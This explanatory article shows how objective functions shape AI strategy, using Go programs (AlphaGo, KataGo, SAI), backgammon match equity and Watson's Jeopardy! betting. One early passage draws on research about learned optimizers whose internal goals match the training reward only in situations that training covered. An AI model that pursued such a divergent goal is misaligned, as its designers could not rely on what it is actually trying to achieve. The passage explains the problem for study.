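# How objective functions explain differences in AI strategy

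## What an objective function is and how it selects a strategy

An objective function is the quantity that people build, train or tell a system to maximise or minimise. It assigns a number to each possible result, such as the margin at the end of a game, the minutes a delivery takes or the profit from a week of sales. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that control engineers write about costs to be minimised, while machine learning researchers write about rewards to be maximised.

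An objective function ranks results, and so indirectly ranks the strategies that lead to them. Two programs with the same rules, position and calculating ability can still make different moves if one maximises points and the other maximises the chance of winning. A correct move can therefore look like a mistake to a user who thinks the program is maximising something else.

### Reward, return and utility

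Reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions, has a standard way to write an objective. The program, or agent, observes a situation, acts and receives a number, the reward. Then the cycle repeats. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation, and in a game it is the same thing as a strategy. The agent's objective is the total reward it can expect over the whole run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

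V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ ]

Here π (pi) is the policy and V(π) is its value, the number to maximise. The rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the numbers the agent receives at each step, from the present step, 0, to the last, n. The sum inside the brackets is the return. E means the expected value, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. An average is needed because chance can make the same policy produce different returns. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks a reward more for each step of delay.

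According to Murphy, the discount factor γ has two roles. When it is below 1, it keeps the total reward finite in a task with no end, and it favours speed. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At γ = 0, the agent considers only its immediate reward. One can also interpret γ as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. On either reading, γ is as much a part of the objective as the rewards are, and changing it can change the best policy even when the rewards stay the same. For example, suppose an agent can have 1 point now or 2 points ten steps later. At γ = 0.99, the later points are worth about 1.8, so the agent should wait. At γ = 0.9, they are worth about 0.7, so it should take the single point.

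Philosophers and economists describe the same kind of choice in terms of utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for whoever decides. Briggs's 2014 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, summarises the theory as a rule to choose the act with the highest expected utility. It defines expected utility as the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it. Murphy treats maximising expected reward as an instance of this principle. The term utility is still useful because the points a player scores don't always measure how good the outcome is for that player. Ten points may be worth ten times as much as one, or exactly the same as one to a player who only has to finish ahead.

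Researchers disagree about whether every goal can be expressed this way. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out what requirements goals must meet for this to hold, without affirming or refuting the hypothesis outright. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies to a paper by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who held that one number can represent weighted mixtures of aims, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. The reply contests their preference for a single number over methods that keep several objectives separate. A single number is a reasonable way to express the goal of a game with a score or a shop with a profit. Where several aims compete, as in medicine, somebody has to decide how much each aim counts before there is a single number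 to maximise.

### How a system gets its objective

The most direct way to select a strategy with an objective function is to search at the moment of decision. A route planner, for example, generates candidate routes, scores each one and returns the best. If an engineer replaces travel time with fuel use in the scoring rule, the next route it returns can differ. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for systems like this, which search internally for plans or outputs that score high on an objective represented inside the system.

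The reward shapes a trained network's behavior indirectly. Over many rounds, a learning algorithm adjusts the network's parameters so that its actions earn more reward. Once training stops, as Hubinger and colleagues observe, the network's output no longer depends on the objective that shaped it. An engineer could delete the reward code and the agent would go on acting as before. The reward explains how the policy came about, roughly as a designer's purpose explains a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without calculating anything. Hubinger and colleagues also consider networks that learn to run their own search, using a criterion that no programmer wrote. That criterion may agree with the training reward only in the situations that training covered.

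Users of language models can also write the goal into the prompt. The closest formal concept in Murphy's survey is the goal-conditioned policy, which takes both the situation and a goal as input, so that one trained policy can serve many goals. The goal can be a sentence, and if the situation is given as an image, a program can compute the reward by measuring how closely the image matches the sentence. An instruction such as "maximise your profit" resembles such a goal because it is an input that the user can change in seconds. But a language model need not contain any step that computes profit and picks the highest figure. How well its output serves the goal depends on how training has shaped its response to such instructions, so a goal in a prompt guarantees less than a goal in a scoring rule.

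Real systems mix these methods. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) describes Go programs of the AlphaGo Zero type, which learn from a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. They then search at every move, using the win probabilities they have learned to predict.

### A safe move and a gamble

In this invented example, the choice of move depends on the objective. A player has the last move of a game and two options. The safe move gains 1 point for certain. The gamble gains 10 points with probability 0.4 and loses 4 points with probability 0.6, so on average it gains 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6 points.

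A player who maximises expected points gambles whatever the score, because the gamble's expected 1.6 points exceed the safe move's 1. For a player who maximises the chance of finishing ahead, the best move depends on the score. When the scores are level, the safe move is better because it wins for certain, while the gamble wins 40% of the time. When the player is 5 points behind, the gamble is better because it produces a 5-point lead in 40% of cases, while the safe move leaves a deficit of 4 and no chance of winning. The player therefore switches from caution to risk without any change in objective or temperament.

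Both players maximise expected utility. For one of them utility is the number of points, and for the other it is 1 for finishing ahead and 0 for anything else, a draw included. With whole-number scores, the possible positions fall into four bands:

| Before the last move | Chance of finishing ahead: safe move | Chance of finishing ahead: gamble | Best move for winning | Best move for expected points |
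|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more behind | 0% | 0% | either | gamble |
| 1 to 9 behind | 0% | 40% | gamble | gamble |
| level, or up to 4 ahead | 100% | 40% | safe move | gamble |
| 5 or more ahead | 100% | 100% | either | gamble |

The two objectives conflict only when the player is level or up to 4 points ahead. With a lead of 5 or more, neither move can lose the game, so an objective that counts only wins gives no reason to prefer either. Pasqualini and colleagues make the same point about Go, where all winning final positions are equivalent for a program that maximises its win rate. By the same logic, such a program has reason to take risks when it is behind.

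So the best move depends on the objective as well as the rules. At level scores, a player maximising points and a player maximising the chance of winning should choose differently between the same two options. The table also shows that a move does not always reveal the player's objective. Both objectives recommend the gamble from 5 points behind, so an onlooker who sees it cannot tell which one the player is pursuing. The same gamble at level scores would rule out a player who maximises the chance of winning, provided the player had calculated correctly.

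The dice game Pig has the same split. A player rolls a die as often as she likes and adds up the results, but a 1 wipes out the points from that turn and passes the die. The first player to reach 100 wins. Science News' *Playing Pig, Optimally* reports an analysis by Todd Neller and Clifton Presser of Gettysburg College, which grew out of Neller's insight that maximising the points from a turn differs from playing to win. Suppose a player has 78 points banked and 20 more in the current turn, and her opponent has 99. Another roll adds no points on average, because five faces of the die add a total of 20 (2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) and the remaining face loses 20. But any roll except a 1 wins the game, so rolling again gives her a five in six chance of winning at once. If she stops on 98, her chance of winning drops to one in seven, because the opponent needs only one roll that is not a 1.

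### Stated, inferred and intended objectives

So far, "objective" has meant the stated objective, which is the goal that someone wrote down in code, a reward or a prompt. An inferred objective is a goal that an observer attributes to a system from its behaviour, such as when someone watches it play a game and concludes that it is trying to score points. The intended objective is what the designers or users wanted the system to achieve.

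An advertising system that Murphy describes can illustrate the difference between a stated objective, an intended objective and a purpose that an observer infers. The system chooses which advertisement to show on a web page, and its reward amounts to the expected number of clicks, so clicks are the stated objective. If the advertiser intends sales, clicks are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what someone wants. A visitor who kept seeing lurid pictures might infer that the system's purpose was to shock, which nobody stated or intended.

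Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini drew a similar distinction in the first post of DeepMind's safety research blog, which *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced. According to Analytics India Magazine's summary, they separate an ideal specification (the wishes), a design specification (the blueprint engineers use to build the system) and a revealed specification (the behaviour).

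Hubinger and colleagues define the inferred objective more precisely. Their "behavioral objective" is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers from actions the reward they would maximise, would recover. They imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in all of those mazes, and only a maze with blue doors and other red objects would separate them. A system can therefore have the "wrong objective" either because the designers stated something other than what they intended, or because training produced a policy that serves something other than what they stated.

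### When an objective explains a difference

An objective explains a difference in behaviour if changing the objective alone changes the behaviour. A controlled change of objective tests this by keeping the task, model and data the same. If two programs differ in both training data and objective, comparing them cannot show which difference made them play differently.

Without such a comparison, an observer can nearly always find some goal that fits. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 for doing whatever the cap in fact does and 0 otherwise. That function explains nothing about why the cap behaves as it does.

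Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) build a formal test on the same idea in *Discovering Agents*. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably choose another price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. Their smallest example puts a mouse in the middle of three squares, where it chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Cheese lies on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. A mouse that chooses right finds the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and one that chooses left finds it 30% of the time. If an experimenter reverses the odds for the cheese, the two figures swap, and a mouse that is aware of the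 change should go left. If it does, the experimenter has evidence that the cheese was the reason for its choice.

An experiment that changes a system's objective must give its policy a chance to adapt. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before a policy is settled, when it can still adapt, from those made afterwards, when it cannot. Most trained agents have a frozen policy and would adopt a different one only after retraining, so if an experimenter edits the reward of a finished agent and sees no change, the result doesn't show whether the reward shaped the policy. The right experiment therefore depends on how the system got its objective. For a program that searches, an experimenter can change the scoring rule and look at the next move. A trained agent has to be trained again from the start with the new reward and the same network and procedure. For a language model, the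 experimenter can change the sentence that states the goal and leave the rest of the prompt alone.

Whether a change of objective changes the player's move also depends on the position. In the game with the safe move and the gamble, a player who is 5 points behind gambles whether its objective is points or wins, so an experimenter who tested only that position might conclude that the objective made no difference. When the scores are level, switching the objective from points to wins changes the player's choice from the gamble to the safe move.

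## Go programs: winning against winning by more

In Go, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround at the end of the game, and the second player gets a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points. The player with the higher score wins, whether by half a point or by fifty.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, was known for giving up points late in games while keeping its lead. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) cites moves 210 and 214 from a game in Antti Törmänen's book on AlphaGo, and many other games in the book that neither side resigned. Commentators took such moves for mistakes because human players estimate the score as they play. Late in the game, when most of the territory is settled, they expect a good move to gain as many points as possible, so they assume that a player who gives up two points for nothing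 has miscounted or become careless.

But AlphaGo's training reward counted only wins, not margins. Morandin and colleagues use a formula for the chance of winning that makes it easy to see how little a point matters once the lead is large:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(lead + x)))

Here the lead is the expected final margin with komi counted, and x is any extra bonus given to the player. The number β (beta) measures how certain the margin is, so a higher β means less chance of an upset. If β = 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, a player who is 20 points ahead wins 99.995% of the time, and still wins 99.988% of the time after giving away two points. If a player who is 1 point ahead gives away the same two points, their chance of winning falls from 62% to 38%.

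### Risk when ahead and when behind

A player can also change β. Settling the remaining disputes on the board raises it, and starting a messy fight lowers it. Suppose that a player can leave the position alone (β = 0.5), give up 2 points to simplify it (β = 1.5) or give up 2 points to complicate it (β = 0.2). The formula then gives these chances of winning:

| Expected margin now | Leave it alone | Give up 2 points to simplify | Give up 2 points to complicate |
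|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points ahead | 92% | 99% | 65% |
| 5 points behind | 8% | under 0.01% | 20% |

A player who maximises the expected margin leaves the position alone in both rows, because the other options lower that margin by 2 points. A player who maximises the chance of winning gives up the 2 points in both rows, to make the result more certain when ahead and less certain when behind. This preference reverses as it did between the safe move and the gamble, except that the player now accepts a worse average result.

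*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) observes that strong players of many strategy games favour simple options when winning and seek complications when losing. A post in the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?* allows for cases where the Go program KataGo is about to play a move that loses points but improves its winning chances.

This way of playing affects the margins of a player's wins and losses. The mathematics magazine Chalkdust analysed a game in which a player chooses how many coins to flip, gaining a point for each head and losing one for each tail. The expected score is zero whatever the player chooses. The best way to win is to stop flipping once far enough ahead and to gamble heavily when behind, which tends to produce either a narrow win or a bad loss. The average margin is still zero, so it can't be used to measure the player's skill.

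### Why perfect players would not differ in results

With perfect play, maximising score and maximising wins produce the same winner from every Go position, though not always the same margin. Go has no dice and no hidden information, so each position has a fixed margin, counting komi, that results when both sides play perfectly for score. If that margin is above zero, a perfect player wins under either objective. Maximising score secures at least that margin, while maximising wins may secure any margin above zero. If the margin is below zero, the player loses to a perfect opponent under either objective.

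Real players can't calculate to the end of the game, so a move could lead to a range of final margins, and the move with the best average margin may not be the one that wins most often. This difference between the objectives shrinks as play improves. Morandin and colleagues believed that their program played perfectly or almost perfectly on a 7×7 board. Its estimate of the fair komi was 9 points, and they estimated that half a point more than the fair value was enough for it to win with 95% confidence.

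Nobody knows what perfect play is on a full board, so it is hard to say exactly how many points a move has lost. Husna and Müller (2025) therefore tested KataGo on endgame puzzles, where exact solutions exist.

### A program trained on score

Many Go programmers assumed that a program trained to maximise score would fail. One argument was that a single point can change the winner, which might make training unstable. Pasqualini and colleagues found no published evidence for the assumption, so they trained such a program. They started from Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, and replaced its win-or-loss target with the final score difference. They used a 9×9 board to save computing time.

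In each training cycle the program played 2,000 games against itself, and the researchers retrained its network on recent games. The new network then played 400 games against the best earlier one and replaced it if it won at least 55%. This test counted wins, so the researchers were looking for a network that won games by maximising score. They stopped after 1.4 million games of self-play, when 40 cycles had passed without a new best network.

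The score-trained program played competently but was much weaker than SAI, the same group's program trained on wins and losses. It was rated about 1,500 Elo points lower, which implies that it would beat SAI about once in 5,600 games. Its best network won 48% of its games against an early SAI network rated 3,000 and 15.5% against one rated 3,500.

It also played 15 games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, and lost 14, although it held a clear advantage several times. It would not sacrifice a few stones for a better final result. In balanced positions where a narrow win was available, it repeatedly tried to increase its margin and overreached so badly that it lost. The top row of the table suggests that a player that places no value on safety would behave this way.

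It is harder to say how much of the 1,500-point gap comes from the objective. Elo counts only wins, which is not what the score-trained program was trained to maximize. Its training also stalled early, so some of the gap may reflect poor learning rather than a different aim. The programs also differed in ways other than their objectives. The first SAI run, used as the benchmark, promoted each new network without testing it against the last. SAI also trained on games that started partway through, and its network received some extra information about the position.

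In the tile-laying game Carcassonne, a program won more often when it maximised points than when it maximised wins. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compared two versions of a search program that differed only in their reward. One scored simulated games as +1, 0 or −1 for a win, draw or loss, and the other used the difference in points. The version that used points won 48 games out of 50 when it moved second and 45 out of 50 when it moved first. A likely reason is that the margin gives more information about a simulated game than the result alone. This can make points a better reward than winning itself when a program runs few simulations, and these programs ran only 400.

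### KataGo: a win plus a little score

KataGo, which David Wu developed, plays for both the win and the margin. Wu gives each possible final margin x a utility, here written as one formula:

U(x) = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term, sign(x), is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, b is the width of the board, and x₀ is the margin that the network predicts at the start of each search. The weight c sets how much the score matters. Wu set it at 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 afterwards. The arctan function rises steeply near zero and flattens out on both sides, so points close to the predicted margin count most.

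With c at 0.4, the score term always lies between −0.4 and 0.4. Every win is therefore worth more than 0.6 and every loss less than −0.6, so no margin can make a loss preferable to a win. On a full 19×19 board, gaining two points on the predicted margin adds about 0.027, so KataGo would give up two points to raise its chance of winning by roughly 1.3 percentage points. This figure assumes the final score is known. KataGo averages over a predicted spread of scores, which makes the two points worth somewhat less. A gain of 40 points is worth only about 11 times as much as a gain of two. Wu chose this shape to encourage simple and likely improvements in score without making the program play for large, improbable ones.

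In the endgame, the score term rewards KataGo for keeping points that a program maximising only wins could give away with almost no effect on its chance of winning. Because x₀ changes with the predicted margin, this is as true when KataGo is 30 points ahead as when the game is level. In a handicap game, the stronger player starts far behind, so for a program that maximises only wins, every move may have nearly the same tiny chance of success. The score term still favours moves that narrow the gap.

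KataGo's handicap play has other causes too. Wu made 5% of its training games handicap games, with up to three extra free moves for Black on a full board, and in most of these he adjusted komi to compensate White. He also trained the network to predict the final score and the owner of each point. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, these predictions identify the corner, which the result alone can't do. Wu found that adding these predictions made learning more efficient. A comparison between KataGo and AlphaGo therefore reflects both a change of objective and changes in what the network learns to predict.

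### SAI: winning with a different komi

SAI is still rewarded only for winning, but it takes the score into account by changing komi. A player who wants to win by at least 10 points can try to win as though the opponent had 10 extra points. The network estimates the lead and β from the formula above, which together give the chance of winning under any bonus. To train these estimates, Morandin and colleagues started about a third of the training games from mid-game positions and reset komi to make each position even, so a small loss of points could decide the result.

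When SAI chooses a move, two settings, λ (lambda) and μ (mu), control how it adjusts komi. With both at 0, it maximises the ordinary chance of winning. With both at 1, it compares moves as though komi made the current position even. Values in between move komi part of the way. If the two settings differ, SAI averages the chance of winning over the range of komi between those two settings.

For the player who is 20 points ahead with β at 0.5, giving away two points lowers the program's evaluation by less than a hundredth of a percentage point when both settings are 0. When both are 1, the evaluation falls from 50% to 27%. The program then has a strong reason to keep the points, but it also stops giving up points to make a win safer. In the table, giving up 2 points to simplify a 5-point lead raised the chance of winning from 92% to 99%. With both settings at 1, SAI would rate that trade at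 5%, compared with 50% for leaving the position alone.

Morandin and colleagues report that human players who checked the games found fewer suboptimal moves by SAI than by Leela Zero. SAI also beat a professional-level player after giving up 6 additional points. Changing komi also helps a program that is behind, because it moves the evaluation away from 0% to a range where good moves stand out. SAI recovered from very severe disadvantages, though against weaker opponents.

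Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a related method, which KataGo's developers used to train the program for a problem where the goal was the best possible score. They set komi close to whatever KataGo then estimated to be fair, so it had to play precisely for score to win.

### Why indifference leads to regular losses

One can object that indifference to the margin doesn't explain why AlphaGo lost points so regularly. An indifferent program has no reason to give up points, and many of these losses don't make the win any safer.

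A Go program that ignores the margin of victory tends to lose points, partly because a move can match the best available score but never exceed it. Suppose one move keeps every point and 20 others lose at least one point but still win. A program that picks among the 21 without regard to score will lose points about 95% of the time.

However, programs don't pick moves at random. AlphaZero-style programs, including KataGo, use a network to suggest likely moves before the search examines them. Wu notes that when moves have equal estimated values, the search examines them roughly in proportion to how strongly the network suggests them. The network learned its suggestions from its own earlier searches, and if those searches ignored the margin, nothing corrected a habit of playing slack moves. AlphaZero also resigned lost games during training, so it had less practice in positions where the result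 was already clear. KataGo plays its training games to the end.

Small errors in the network's estimates can also affect which move the program chooses. The online post *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer* points out that the network slightly overestimates some positions and underestimates others, depending on the patterns of stones it recognises. If two moves have true winning chances of 99.995% and 99.988%, a tiny error can make the program rank the worse one first.

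A program can therefore give away points without raising its chance of winning. Its objective doesn't reward keeping points it doesn't need to win, and its network and search determine which points it loses. The best evidence for the objective's role comes from SAI, because its settings can be changed during play without changing the trained network. In tests on the 7×7 board, Morandin and colleagues found that a higher λ made the program more likely to choose the best move in winning positions where the score was still undecided.

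### KataGo against Shin Jin-seo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap in his favour. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, the two stones were worth roughly 18 points. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that Shin lost the first game after an error in one corner, although his estimated chance of winning had been above 99%. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

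Before the match, Shin put his chances of winning below 10% in a fighting game and at 60 to 70% if he could reach the endgame (*Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*, Korea JoongAng Daily). These estimates suggest that KataGo would have benefited from complicating the game when it was behind. Yet Shin said afterwards that even when KataGo is behind, "it doesn't take desperate risks" (*Humans strike back*, The Korea Times, 2026).

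KataGo's score term could produce this restraint. Suppose KataGo predicts an 18-point loss and a 2% chance of winning. A gamble would raise that chance to 5% but increase the usual loss to 40 points. With c at 0.4, the higher chance of winning adds 0.06 to the expected utility, but the larger losses subtract about 0.2. KataGo would therefore avoid the gamble, while a program that maximised only its chance of winning would take it.

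KataGo's training may also explain its patience. It learned to estimate its chance of winning by playing against itself, so a trick that would fool a tired human but not another copy of KataGo does little to raise the estimate. Patience may also have been the better policy, since KataGo won the first game from a position that looked hopeless and cut Shin's lead by more than 13 points in the second. Three games and one player's impression are too little evidence to choose between these explanations. A useful test would be to run KataGo from the same losing positions with c set to 0 and see whether it starts to gamble.

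## Backgammon and Jeopardy!: how the score changes the right move

A Go program that maximises its chance of winning values a narrow win and a large one equally. In backgammon, the size of a win can matter, and how much it matters depends on the score.

In backgammon, each player moves fifteen checkers around a board of 24 points according to the roll of two dice, and the first to take them all off wins. Under GNU Backgammon's *Rules of the Game*, a loser who has taken off at least one checker loses a single stake, while one who has taken off none loses a gammon, which counts double. Players often play a match to a fixed number of points, so a gammon can give the winner two points instead of one. The doubling cube, which players can use to raise the stakes, plays no part at the scores discussed here.

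Match equity is the chance of winning the match from a given score. When two equal players each need one more point, each has a match equity of 50%. A gammon is worth no more than a single win at that score, because either one ends the match.

Now suppose that one player needs two points and her opponent needs one. A single win makes the score level and gives her a 50% chance of winning the match. A gammon wins it at once, and any loss ends it. Without gammons she would have to win two games in a row, which would happen 25% of the time. A contributor to the website Backgammon Galore used a backgammon program to calculate her real chance and got 32.3%. Gammons account for the difference:

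P(match) = ½ × P(win the game) + ½ × P(win a gammon)

The first probability includes gammons. At this score, called gammon-go, an extra percentage point of gammons is worth as much to her as an extra percentage point of wins.

### An opening roll of 5-2

Players number the points from 24, where their rearmost checkers start, down to 1. With an opening roll of 5-2, the best way to play the 5 is to move a checker from point 13 to point 8. The player must then choose how to play the 2. The splitting play moves one of the two rearmost checkers from 24 to 22, which helps them escape later. The building play moves another checker from 13 to 11, where it can help block the opponent's rear checkers.

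Keith (2006), in *Backgammon Openings*, compared the plays using rollouts by the program GNU Backgammon. In a rollout, the program plays a position against itself many times and averages the results. The splitting play won 50.07% of games and the building play 49.70%. But the building play won more gammons, 14.42% against 13.34%, and also lost more, 14.14% against 13.27%. Combining these rates with the match equities gives a different best play at different scores:

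| Points needed (player, opponent) | Match chance: splitting | Match chance: building | Better play | Keith's equity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 50.1% | 49.7% | splitting | 0.0074 |
| 2, 1 | 31.7% | 32.1% | building | 0.0142 |
| 1, 2 | 68.4% | 67.8% | splitting | 0.0248 |

The last column uses the programs' usual scale, on which a guaranteed single win is worth 1 and a guaranteed single loss is worth −1. When both players need one point, the splitting play has an equity of 0.0014 and the building play has −0.0060. At gammon-go, the splitting play has 0.2682 and the building play has 0.2824.

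The position, the program and the rates are the same in every row, and only the value of each result changes. The player wants to win the match at every score, but a gammon helps her more at gammon-go. Someone who counted only games won would call the building play a mistake there, because it wins slightly fewer of them.

Out of habit, players can overlook how the score changes the right move. Keith reports that all sixteen experts in a 1984 survey by Bill Robertie chose the building play. In the rollouts, that play is clearly best only at gammon-go.

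One weakness of Keith's table is that a single set of rates can't show how players would change their later moves to suit the score. Backgammon Galore's *Rollouts of Opening Replies* gives the same warning about its companion tables, whose values for particular scores are less dependable because they come from general rollouts. Users of another program, eXtreme Gammon, have run rollouts at the scores themselves. In eXtreme Gammon's *Opening at 1 away*, the splitting play is also better for the 5-2, by 0.0087 when both players need one point and by 0.0208 when the player needs one and the opponent two. Both gaps are close to Keith's.

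In rollouts of an opening 6-2, the higher-rated play changes with the score. The cautious play moves one checker from 24 to 18 and another from 13 to 11. The bold play moves a single checker from 13 to 5, a valuable point where the opponent may hit it and send it back to the start. When both players need one point, eXtreme Gammon gives the cautious play an equity of +0.0130 and the bold one −0.0139, or winning chances of 50.65% and 49.31%. At gammon-go, it rates the bold play higher, at +0.2833 against +0.2793. The bold play wins 1.6 percentage points fewer games than the cautious play but 1.8 points more gammons.

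That second difference is only about a tenth of a percentage point of match equity, though the program reports 99.7% confidence in the ranking. The opponent's play changes too. After the cautious play, the player wins a gammon in 15.2% of games when both need one point, but in only 12.6% at gammon-go. A likely reason is that at gammon-go the opponent will give up some chances of winning the game to avoid losing a gammon.

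### How Watson chose a wager

On the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, contestants build up a score in dollars, and the one with the most at the end wins. Three clues in each game are Daily Doubles. The player who finds one places a bet and then answers it alone. The bet can be anything from $5 to the player's whole score, or to a fixed limit for the round if that is higher. In Final Jeopardy, the last clue, all the players write down secret bets before they see it.

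IBM's question-answering system Watson played a televised two-game match in February 2011 against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's greatest champions. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, describe how they programmed its bets. In more than 100 practice games before the broadcast, its objective was to maximise its chance of winning, and it valued dollars only as a means to that end. For a Daily Double it calculated:

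E(bet) = p × V(score + bet) + (1 − p) × V(score − bet)

Here p is Watson's estimated chance of answering correctly. Watson had to bet before seeing the clue, so a statistical model estimated p from how many earlier clues in the category Watson had got right and wrong. V is Watson's chance of winning the game from the position after the bet, and E is its overall chance of winning if it makes that bet. Watson could calculate E for each permitted bet and look for the highest value.

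To estimate V, the team built a simulator of the game from records of about 3,000 past episodes. It randomly chose who buzzed and who answered correctly, without using real clues, at rates that matched human contestants of different strengths. A neural network then learned from millions of simulated games to predict Watson's chance of winning from the three scores and the remaining clues. The simulator predicted that Watson would win 72.4% of games against former champions, and Watson won 70.9% of the 55 it played.

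### A bet of $6,700

In one of the practice games, Watson had $11,000 and its two opponents had $4,200 each when it found a Daily Double early in the second round. It had answered all four earlier clues in the category correctly, so its estimated chance of answering this one correctly was at the maximum of 75%. Watson bet $6,700 and got the answer right.

Watson had more than twice as much money as either opponent and bet over half of it, which most people would find strange. Human contestants tend to bet round sums such as $1,000 or $2,000, rarely go above $5,000, and bet less when they are ahead.

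The formula alone gave an even larger bet, about $9,300. With p at 45% it would have given the minimum of $5, and at 85% the full $11,000. A player who maximised expected dollars would make the same bets at 45% and 85%, but would stake the full $11,000 at 75% too, because each dollar staked with a 75% chance of being right gains 50 cents on average.

Watson's objective favours holding some money back because an extra dollar adds more to a player's chance of winning when the player has few. After a $9,300 bet, Watson would have $20,300 if it was right and $1,700 if it was wrong. At the best bet, the expected gain and loss in its chance of winning from staking one more dollar are equal. Since a right answer was three times as likely as a wrong one, a dollar had to add about three times as much to Watson's chance of winning at $1,700 as at $20,300.

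Two limits on risk reduced Watson's bet from $9,300 to $6,700. One subtracted a penalty that grew with the spread between the results of a right and a wrong answer. The other capped how much a wrong answer could reduce Watson's chance of winning. If Watson missed at $6,700, it would have $4,300 and still be $100 ahead of both opponents. In detailed simulations, the smaller bet lowered its overall chance of winning from 76.6% to 76.4%, but raised its chance of winning after a wrong answer by more than 10 percentage points.

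A player who cared only about winning and had perfect estimates would not need these limits. Tesauro and colleagues added them because the formula took on "a frightening amount of risk" and because the network, the simulator and the confidence estimate could all be wrong. In some late positions the network's bets were too large, and the cap even improved Watson's chances. Across all Daily Doubles, the limits reduced the average risk of a bet from 16.4% to 11.3% and lowered the chance of winning a whole game by 0.3 percentage points. The limits therefore partly reflect a second aim, avoiding disasters, and partly protect against bad estimates.

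### When the best bet jumps

Late in a game, a small change in the score can greatly affect a player's chance of winning. A player can at most double their money in Final Jeopardy, so a leader with more than twice the second player's score can't lose if they bet sensibly. In another practice game, Watson had $19,800, its opponents had $14,300 and $13,000, and the four clues left after the Daily Double were worth $2,400 in total.

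Watson's chances of winning first peaked at a bet of about $3,000. A wrong answer would then leave it with $16,800, just above the $16,700 the second player could reach by taking every remaining clue. Its chances rose steeply for bets from $6,400 up, because a right answer could then lead to double the second player's score. They peaked again near $12,000, where a right answer would secure the win, according to Tesauro and colleagues.

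A bet of $5,000 falls between the two peaks in Watson's chance of winning, at $3,000 and $12,000. With that bet, Watson could lose the lead by answering wrong but couldn't guarantee a win by answering right. A player who maximised expected dollars would have no particular reason to bet $3,000 or $12,000.

### Final Jeopardy and second place

For Final Jeopardy, Watson estimated its chance of being right from the category title. It then calculated the probability of each of the eight combinations of right and wrong answers by the three players. It combined these with about 10,000 simulated sets of human bets and chose the bet that won most often. This is a best response, the strategy that does best against the opponents' expected behavior. The team considered calculating an equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone, but doubted that ordinary contestants would follow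 one.

In Final Jeopardy, a small bet can give a player a better chance of winning than a large one. Suppose the leader has $12,000, the second player has $8,500, and the third is too far behind to matter. The leader usually bets $5,001, so that a right answer beats the second player even if she doubles her score. If he is wrong, he drops to $6,999. The second player then wins with any bet of $1,500 or less, whether or not she is right, because she keeps at least $7,000. If she bets everything, she also needs a right answer.

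Average contestants get about half of these clues right, and they tend to be right or wrong together. Given the correlation Tesauro and colleagues found, the leader is wrong and the second player right only about 17.5% of the time. If the leader makes the usual bet, the small bet therefore wins about 50% of the time and the large one about 17.5%.

A leader who expects the small bet can counter it with a small bet of his own. Watson sometimes calculated that it should do this when it was ahead, but the team treated these positions as an exception to its usual betting rules. The advantage depended on uncertain estimates of human behaviour. The team also worried that a small bet followed by a wrong answer would look bad, a concern that the chance of winning did not capture.

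Before the televised match, they changed the objective itself. After a long debate they gave Watson full credit for finishing first, half for second and none for third. They called the result match equity too, although in backgammon the term means only the chance of winning. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, the new objective can be rewritten:

P(first) + ½ × P(second) = ½ + ½ × [P(first) − P(third)]

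In the televised match, Watson would therefore make a larger bet only if it raised the chance of finishing first by more than it raised the chance of finishing third. Suppose a small bet gives chances of 50%, 40% and 10% for first, second and third place, while a large bet gives 54%, 26% and 20%. The large bet is better under the practice-game objective, which counts only first place, but the small bet scores higher under the televised one, by 70% to 67%, because second place counts as half a win.

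### Better betting and stranger numbers

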